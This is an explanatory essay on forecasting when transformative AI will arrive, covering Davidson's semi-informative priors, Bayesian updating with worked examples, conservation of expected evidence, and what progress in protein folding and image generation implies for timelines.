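The simplest prior comes from the mathematician Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each year since the field of AI began in 1956 counts as one trial, there had been 64 failures to build AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or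 about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this much too high. Under the same rule, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The second figure becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, though nothing about AI has changed. He therefore used a more general formula:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

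Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures reduce the chance. Laplace's rule sets N at 2 and v at 1. Davidson also mostly used 1 for v, but his central choice for N was 300. When v is 1, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so someone who chose 300 for N in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within about three centuries.

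After 64 failures, the chance for the next year falls only from 1/300 to 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. On his approach, anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

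He chose 300 by comparing AGI with other classes of projects and inventions. One class consisted of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The start date matters less when the first-trial chance is low. Someone could argue that serious attempts began only in about 2000, when as much computing power as a human brain uses became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, that raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With N at 300, it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because most of the scepticism comes from the low first-trial chance, so leaving out the failures before 2000 changes little.

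The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so these definitions would fit many more trials in before 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
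|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, using a weighted average that included a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He found any probability from 1% to 18% plausible for that date.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the approach useless, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this. He also modelled AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete in order, and after a few decades the chance of success on the next trial was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model. That answers the worry about coin tosses, but the choice of 1/300 still rests on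 judgement. His prior is most useful for showing how far other evidence has to move the estimate. Cotra's 35% for 2036 is more than four times his 8%. The two events are not identical, but what she knew about actual AI systems has to justify most of the difference.

### Why one year misleads

Even the most likely year usually has a small probability. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The most likely years on the report's curve were 2038 to 2045, each with a probability of a little over 2%.

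Quoting medians can also make people seem further apart than they are. If two forecasters assume constant hazard rates and their medians are 14 and 28 years away, they put the chance of arrival within ten years at 39% and 22%, so both would want to prepare for an early arrival.

*AI 2027* shows how unclear a year in a title can be as a forecast. According to one co-author, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He had moved to 2028 by the time the draft was nearly finished, but changing all the dates would have been a lot of work. Lifland's median was 2031. In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to write what they thought was most likely on the main points, though it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode for the dates. They also had to fill in many details they knew were unlikely.

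Many readers took 2027, the scenario's year, as a median. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and some compared 2027 with his new median of 2030. This made the delay look like three years, but his median had moved by only about two. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but admitted that it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find. The Guardian and three other papers also treated the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, though it used Lifland's settings.

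A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that building a public scenario around the most likely year was slightly disingenuous, and feared that people would dismiss the whole argument once 2027 had passed. The co-author replied that using the most likely year is acceptable if it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors openly say that it is the mode. The second condition caused most of the confusion, because few people who heard the title ever saw the medians.

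The same reader asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in probabilities. Somebody suggested giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, as American universities do with admitted students' test scores. The reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This leaves out most of the distribution, but it conveys the early risk and the uncertainty, and a listener can remember it.

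### How wide a distribution should be

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over decades. Well-informed people from several fields disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and a narrow forecast gives little weight to the possibility that some of them understand the matter better than the forecaster. Many of these people also have wide distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three forecasts is a reasonable approach.

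Ord's own median is 2038, and he gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, 20% within five, and 10% that it takes more than a century. These figures imply a hazard rate that climbs from about 3.5% a year to 6.5% in the years before 2038, then averages 1.8% for the rest of the hundred years. As with Cotra's forecast, the question is why the chance should fall so far if the peak years pass without success. Doubt about whether present methods can work at all would again be part of the answer.

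One person who replied on the forum accepted the wide distribution but not Ord's advice to put more effort into projects with distant payoffs. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argued that most people should still plan for early arrival, because they can target their work better at a world like today's and because such work usually remains useful if AI comes later. This disagreement is about what the work would achieve, so a better probability distribution wouldn't settle it. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines*, another forum post, was closer to Ord, arguing that people plan too much around a median year and would make more robust plans if they used the whole distribution.

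Another reader objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI are different events. AI might double the rate of technological progress long before it made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord answered that a precise test, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, makes forecasters argue about the last 1%, which hardly matters for his purpose. But if his threshold is vague, some of the width of his distribution comes from uncertainty about what counts as transformative AI, and research on AI progress can't reduce that uncertainty.

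A wider distribution also isn't always a humbler one. In an imaginary conversation in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), one character insists that anyone who might be wrong should adopt a more spread-out forecast, and therefore a later date. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a distribution with a median 50,000 years away. It is far more spread out, but it gives about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim. Knowing that a forecast might be wrong isn't enough to determine whether it should move earlier or later. Ord avoids this mistake by widening towards the forecasts of people on both sides, though his result then depends on whose forecasts he includes.

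### Refusing to give numbers

In the same essay, Yudkowsky declines to name a year or a set of probabilities. He fears that his "verbalized probabilities will be stupider than" his intuitions if he relies on them. He also worries that talking about dates is bad for people's mental health.

This rests on the view that almost nobody can predict when a new technology will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, which was within two years of when supercomputers reached the speed he thought it needed. Strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge. Moravec could measure the first but not the other two. Yudkowsky thinks that adding wide error bars to such an estimate doesn't fix it.

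He concedes that he can't avoid having a distribution. He writes that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050. Other people's choices also imply a distribution. Suppose someone can do a quick project now or a five-year project that would be worth twice as much if transformative AI didn't arrive first and nothing if it did. If they want to maximise expected value, it makes sense to choose the quick project only if they think the chance of arrival within five years is at least 50%. Someone who has never written down a number may not notice that their choice assumes one that high.

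Nobody can score an unstated forecast, either. One critic thought it rude of Yudkowsky to attack people who made clear predictions when he had published none. Someone else defended him because he had clearly said that the dates Cotra gave in 2020 were too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that he also offered the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. The bet will have a result, but either result would be weak evidence about anyone's judgement, because it is a single forecast at even odds. "Well before 2050" provides even weaker evidence, because it could still look right in the early 2040s even if nothing had happened.

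## How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Once a forecaster has a distribution, she has to decide how much to change it when a new result comes out. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer if she can estimate how probable the result was under each hypothesis about the date. For each hypothesis:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ total

The likelihood is the chance of seeing the result if the hypothesis is true. She multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by its likelihood, then adds up the products to get the total.

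Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2045, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. A company then gives a striking demonstration of a new system. Companies have done this in most recent years, so she would have expected one almost regardless of when transformative AI arrives. She puts the likelihood of such a demonstration at 0.9 if transformative AI arrives in either of the first two periods, and 0.8 if it arrives later or never. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.24, which add up to 0.87. Dividing each product by 0.87 gives her new probabilities of 31%, 41% and 28%.

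Suppose instead that an AI system reaches a certain score on a hard test a year earlier than she had predicted in writing. She thinks the chance of this was 60% if transformative AI is coming by 2030, 40% if it is coming between 2031 and 2045, and 25% otherwise.

| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood of the demonstration | After the demonstration | Likelihood of the early score | After the early score |
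|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2030 | 30% | 0.9 | 31% | 0.6 | 43% |
| Arrival 2031–2045 | 40% | 0.9 | 41% | 0.4 | 39% |
| Later or never | 30% | 0.8 | 28% | 0.25 | 18% |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. The demonstration was about 1.1 times as probable if transformative AI is coming by 2030 as if it is coming after 2045 or never, and the early score was 2.4 times as probable. The score should therefore move her forecast 13 points and the demonstration only one, even if she watched the demonstration five times and read the score in a footnote.

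The likelihoods are her own judgements. Someone else might choose 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 for the early score and get a 36% chance of arrival by 2030. They could then argue about how surprising the score would be if transformative AI were far away, which is easier to discuss than whether the news was "huge".

People who update without doing this arithmetic tend to react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. The study wasn't about AI, but most AI news items are weak signals, so someone who follows the news daily has many chances to overreact.

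### What a success is evidence of

In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had thought a machine would need to be closer to AGI to do that. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the first impressive things AI does will be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A success is therefore evidence about the task as well as about AI. He thinks Deep Blue's methods mostly showed that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, changed his view more because it applied fairly general techniques to a single game. Even so, he didn't claim to know whether AGI would follow such a victory within ten years, because we have only one history to observe.

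A publicized success is harder to interpret when we don't know how many attempts were made. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was unsure whether to be impressed, because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had used on open problems (Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any given open problem if transformative AI is close, and a 2% chance if it is far away. If the company tried one problem and solved it, that success is five times as probable if transformative AI is close. If it tried 100 problems and would have announced any success, it would almost certainly have had one to announce if transformative AI is close, and would have had an 87% chance if it is far away, so the ratio falls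 to about 1.15.

Wiblin recorded his doubts in July. By October, mathematicians had 722 manuscripts to check. Luck is a less plausible explanation for that many, but it would still help to know how many attempts failed.

The way cases are selected can also change what a number measures. Anthropic reported that in 64% of cases, its model Claude Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than the one its staff took. But the company had picked cases in which staff thought they had gone wrong. As Wiblin points out, where staff thought they had chosen well, the model proposed something better only 20% of the time, and AI systems judged the proposals.

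### Counting the same news twice

A new model often beats expectations on several tests at once. If the forecaster in the example sees three early scores and applies the likelihoods 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 each time, her probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 30% to 68%. This is right only if the three results are independent given the arrival date. If the tests all measure programming and the same model took all three, they amount to little more than one result.

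She should instead ask how probable the second score was given the first. A model that has beaten her forecast on one programming test will probably beat it on another, regardless of when transformative AI arrives. If she sets the likelihoods for the second score at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, her probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 43% to 45%.

Forecasters had many opportunities in 2026 to count the same evidence twice. Wiblin lists five developments that made him expect AGI sooner, including these three: useful AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had anticipated, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own work. But businesses were paying for AI partly because the agents worked, and Anthropic's staff were using them too. Once a forecaster has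 allowed for the arrival of useful agents, only the revenue beyond what she would expect such agents to earn is further evidence.

### News that a forecaster can see coming

Before the test score comes out, the forecaster in the example can work out how each result would change her forecast. She gives the early score a 41.5% chance, and it would raise her probability of arrival by 2030 to 43%. Without it, her probability would fall to about 21%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 30%, her current probability.

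This is always true of someone who follows Bayes' rule, and philosophers and forecasters often call it conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. She thought a striking demonstration was 87% likely, so seeing one moves her up by one point, but a year without any would have moved her down by seven. Anyone who moves towards an earlier date after each breakthrough should also move towards a later one when an expected breakthrough doesn't come.

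Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the rule to people who grow more worried about AI each time a better model appears. He asks why they weren't already that worried if they expected the model to be better. He had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that suitably advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built by then. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be more worried than that, so his 5% was too low.

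The same check works for dates. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance by 2035. She is 80% sure that within two years AI will manage week-long engineering projects alone. Seeing this happen would raise her estimate to 40%, and not seeing it would lower her estimate to 10%. Her current estimate should therefore be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%.

A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next change, contrary to a common misunderstanding, as long as her current probability equals the average she expects to hold later. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that she will become far less confident. The same rule limits how likely she can think a large increase is. She should never think there is more than a 50% chance that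 her probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance should therefore be at least 90% confident that her estimate will never reach 20%.

All this assumes her later judgement will be better than her present one. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for someone with a fear of flying, who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. Similarly, a person who gets carried away by product launches shouldn't adopt her launch-day opinion in advance.

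Yudkowsky thinks people who are waiting for an unmistakable sign of AGI won't get one. He draws on a 1968 psychology experiment in which a room slowly filled with smoke. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In his view, people who see smoke are mainly afraid of looking foolish, and a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to remain arguable, so none will make it socially acceptable to act.

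Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which inventors misjudged their own progress. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" and were right. But if experts say "fifty years" both when an invention is decades away and when it is two years away, their saying it should hardly move a forecast.

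Some evidence is still useful, as Yudkowsky's own reaction to AlphaGo shows. A result whose meaning is disputed can still be twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another. Carlsmith also criticises a one-sided version of the view, which he overheard in 2018 from someone who said they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Conservation of expected evidence rules this out.

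### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

A result close to the trend can also move a forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on the existing trend in capabilities, according to Wiblin, but the public saw it as a flop. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) explains how the model and the months before it changed his forecast for the full automation of AI research and development.

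At the start of 2025 he thought it plausible that progress would be very fast, and that by the time of GPT-5, AI might be able to complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The evaluation organisation METR measures this task length, known as a time horizon. The horizon grew quickly in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record, but it didn't reach eight hours. He lowered his probability that full automation would arrive by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

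| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The last column shows the likelihoods implied by his revision, up to a common factor. The revision implies that the year's results were twice as probable if full automation was coming between 2029 and 2032 as they would be if it were coming earlier. He took ten points from the earliest period and gave half of them to the next four years. He was mostly moving away from the fastest hypotheses, and he gave few of the points to the view that progress was about to stop.

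Greenblatt also set out the steps behind the new figure. He expected AI research to speed up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Time horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that level by the start of 2028, and he gave this about a 25% chance. He expected AI to take more than a year to go from that level to automating research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

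Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise his probability for 2033, since a year of growth at or above the trend makes it less likely that progress will soon level off. He judged that this effect was smaller than the loss of the very fast scenarios. Wiblin didn't change his forecast when time horizons kept growing as he expected. Greenblatt had more reason to update on the same kind of result because he had given real weight to much faster growth.

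One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have released the smallest model that could match its competitors and saved its best work for later. If so, an unremarkable GPT-5 was about equally probable under every hypothesis and should hardly change the forecast. The objection affects only part of Greenblatt's case, which also drew on the year's other releases and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. But he could have been wrong about what those releases implied. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, and by July 2026 Wiblin estimated that the doubling time since mid-2024 had been about four months. That is a reason to shift some weight back to the faster hypotheses, although it doesn't show that Greenblatt's revision was a mistake when he made it.

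### How often a forecast should change

Forecasters can check whether a forecast is moving too much even if they can't agree on the likelihoods. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

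Let p be the probability now and q the probability after the next piece of news. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² now and q − q² after the news, so on average it falls by the same amount.

Before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

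A forecast of 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The forecaster should expect the squares of her changes in probability to add up to this amount by the time the question is settled. Suppose she goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, and up to 60% again. Each change adds 0.3², or 0.09, so her total is 0.27, already more than 0.21, and the question is still open. From 60%, she should expect to add another 0.24 before it is settled.

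Exceeding 0.21 on one question isn't proof of a mistake, because 0.21 is only an average. The paper's 2019 version (Augenblick and Rabin) gives limits on how often a correct forecaster can exceed it by a given amount. Someone who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5, by the sharper of the paper's two general formulas. At 0.09 a swing, she would need 28 swings to exceed that. Comparing movement with the average is more useful over many questions. Among more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% too high on average, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

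Frequent revisions are not a problem in themselves. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly, the squares of the later changes should add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p). Going from 30% to 60% in ten steps of three points adds only 0.009 to this sum. Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% added 0.01, when the average sum from 25% could be as high as about 0.19, even though the cut removed two-fifths of his probability for the early years. Large reversals add much more, and a forecaster who keeps making them should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

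### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Opinion about AGI seemed to reverse more than once. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, expectations of early AGI spread through the industry. They faded in the second half of 2025. An article by 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, showed progress at least as fast as before.

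The movement test can't show that people were overreacting here, because it applies to one person's probability of a defined event, while Metaculus reported a date from a changing crowd. Augenblick and Rabin show that no comparable limit exists for someone who reports only the expected value of a quantity, because how far that value can reasonably move depends on how widely the possible values are spread. The same problem applies to a median date. Part of the delay may also be due to a year passing without AGI.

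The article also gives reasons for the change other than mood. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and code, but not at booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from spending longer on each question, which raises the cost of every answer. Wiblin, who wrote the article, said he wasn't confident in this explanation. Six months later he partly withdrew the argument about cost, after a Redwood Research analysis found that AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew longer. A forecaster who had moved their timeline later because of that argument needed to reverse that part of the change, as a correction rather than a swing in mood.

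Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later directed AI at Tesla, is a well-known example of someone who changed his mind. In an October 2025 interview he said that working agents would take about a decade, and called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. Fortune (2025) quotes a podcast host who said the technology community was "experiencing whiplash". By January he had concluded that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December (The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026)). A month later he described an agent that had built a video dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026)).

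Karpathy clearly changed his mind about how useful coding agents were, and Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal of his view. But as Willison (2025) noticed in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy was talking in the October interview about something more like an employee or intern that a company would hire. An agent that finishes a well-described programming job is some evidence that an artificial employee is closer, but it doesn't contradict a forecast that one is ten years away. Tens of thousands of other programmers were impressed that December, many by the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so their reports shouldn't count as tens of thousands of separate results.

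How impressed people are also depends on what they have tried. In October 2026 Karpathy estimated that about six billion people had barely used language models, while about 20 million used the best ones for professional work such as programming and mathematics. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that most professionals still saw a modest benefit, while a very small group were watching "the curve going vertical". If he is right, two people can honestly report opposite impressions in the same week, and neither impression fairly represents what AI can do.

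All of the evidence from the first half of 2026 shortened Wiblin's timeline by about one year, which he thought was typical of people who followed the subject closely. That is a small change compared with the reversals in the public conversation. A further year of evidence has not led the experts to agree, either. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave it about 20% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). To move Erdil from 20% to 50%, a result would have to be four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. No single result of 2026 seems to have moved him that far.

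### Recognising an informative result

Strong evidence is rare, but a forecaster can decide in advance what it would look like by asking what each of her hypotheses predicts. If they all predict a remarkable demonstration next year, seeing one shouldn't change her forecast. A result she would expect by 2028 under one hypothesis but not before 2040 under another deserves much more attention.

It also helps to write the prediction down. At a conference panel where most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years. Two people answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, language puzzles on which AI then scored between 50% and 60%, and said it would not reach 80% or 90%. A few months later,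 a new method reached about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but everyone could see how far the score still was from 80%. The panellists who hadn't answered had no specific prediction to compare with the result.

A forecast and its result have to be measured the same way. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to a leading model's less than 5% of the time, but people had graded the original answers. Wiblin is confident that the models improved a lot, although he suspects that human graders would have been less generous. Until people grade the new answers too, we can't tell how much of the change came from the models.

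Finally, the result should bear on whatever the forecaster thinks still stands between present AI and the event. Wiblin already assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics, so another proof would hardly change his forecast. He pays more attention to two businesses managed by AI systems, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, which were both losing money when he described them. If they began to compete successfully with businesses run by people, he would see that as a very big sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs. A profitable café would matter less to someone who thinks a shortage of computer chips will hold back AI research even after AI can do every researcher's job. She would learn more from seeing how much faster research goes when a company adds AI researchers without adding chips.

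## What progress in images, language, code, robotics and protein folding shows

People who say AI is advancing quickly are usually thinking of some mix of images, chatbots, programming, robots and protein structures. These successes should get very different weights in a forecast, depending on what each system had to learn and how much help it had.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Researchers spent half a century trying to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined but not yet published,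 so nobody can look up the answers.

The main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average of these four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would get about 84. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scores. At 70 the overall shape is right, at 90 the atomic details are right, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

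For proteins unlike any with a known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

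Predicting protein structures was an enormous problem but unusually well suited to machine learning. If a chain of 100 amino acids folded at random, it would take about 10^52 years to reach the right shape. But the target was fixed, predictions could be scored exactly, and the public Protein Data Bank held about 175,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. AlphaFold 2 also used the sequences of related proteins, which gene sequencing had produced in huge numbers. Few jobs offer similar data or scoring. A lawyer or a laboratory manager, for example, has no file of 175,000 past cases with the right answers attached, and no score that shows exactly how far off a decision was.

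We can check this explanation against later contests, because researchers have since applied the same methods to molecules with much less data. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round. For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly unless a similar structure was already known. The reviewers think the more likely reason is that there are far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from, though RNA may simply be harder to predict. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

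Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since 2022 either, but for the opposite reason. Most predictions already match the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls the basic problem "nearly solved". Flat scores can therefore mean either that a method has solved the problem or that it has stopped improving short of a solution, and only detailed knowledge of the field can distinguish the two.

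For its 2026 round, CASP asked laboratories for the kinds of structure that deep learning still predicts poorly, including antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, and molecules that switch between several shapes. According to its timetable, CASP closed the modelling stage on 31 August and holds its conference in December. A big improvement on RNA with hardly any new data would be more informative about timelines than AlphaFold 2 was, because it would suggest that AI had become much better at learning from few examples, which people do in most jobs.

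Even a solved problem can take years to affect the world. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company spun off in 2021 to design drugs with AI, planned to start clinical trials of its first drugs by the end of 2025. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Demis Hassabis, then moved the date to the end of 2026. In November 2026, when it announced $5 billion of new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results but was still preparing for its first trials. A lack of progress in prediction doesn't seem to be the cause, since in February the company had claimed that its newest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug molecules attach to proteins. This kind of delay matters for forecasts of economic change but not for forecasts of capability.

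Anyone who doubted in 2018 that deep learning could solve a hard scientific problem had good reason to change their mind in 2020, after AlphaFold 2. The result is much weaker evidence on whether transformative AI will arrive in 2030 or 2080, because people who expect either date could have predicted that a learning system would eventually master a problem with so much data and such an exact score. AlphaFold 2's use of attention, a technique engineers first developed for machine translation, slightly favours the earlier date. The program can only predict structures, but the methods behind it work in many fields.

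### Image generation

Diffusion models produced the leap in image quality of the early 2020s. To train one, engineers add random noise to a large collection of pictures, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a realistic image appears, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes. Ho, Jain and Abbeel reported in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that the method achieved a record score for realism on a standard set of tiny pictures. Two years later, Stable Diffusion, trained on captioned pictures from the web, could illustrate almost any written description.

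Image generators seem more reliable than they are because viewers forgive small mistakes in pictures. Most people who look at a painting of a harbour won't notice that one rope leads nowhere, but a single wrong character can stop a program from running.

The usual tests are weak too. GenEval, a test from 2023, uses object-detection software to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. Scores have risen from 0.61 in its first year to about 0.90, but many of the remaining failures may be errors by the software. *EPIC* (2026) gave 227 rejected pictures to the language model GPT-5.5, which judged that 190 of them met the requirements. GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, and no human checked its verdicts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) also reports a large gap between human preferences and scores on GenEval and a similar test, DPG-Bench. On DPG-Bench,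 the freely available Qwen-Image scores 88, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 86.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports the opposite order on a much harder test, where GPT-Image-2 scores 10.2 and Qwen-Image scores 2.2. The test has 801 descriptions with constraints that a viewer can check. One asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Under strict marking, a picture passes only if it meets every hard constraint.

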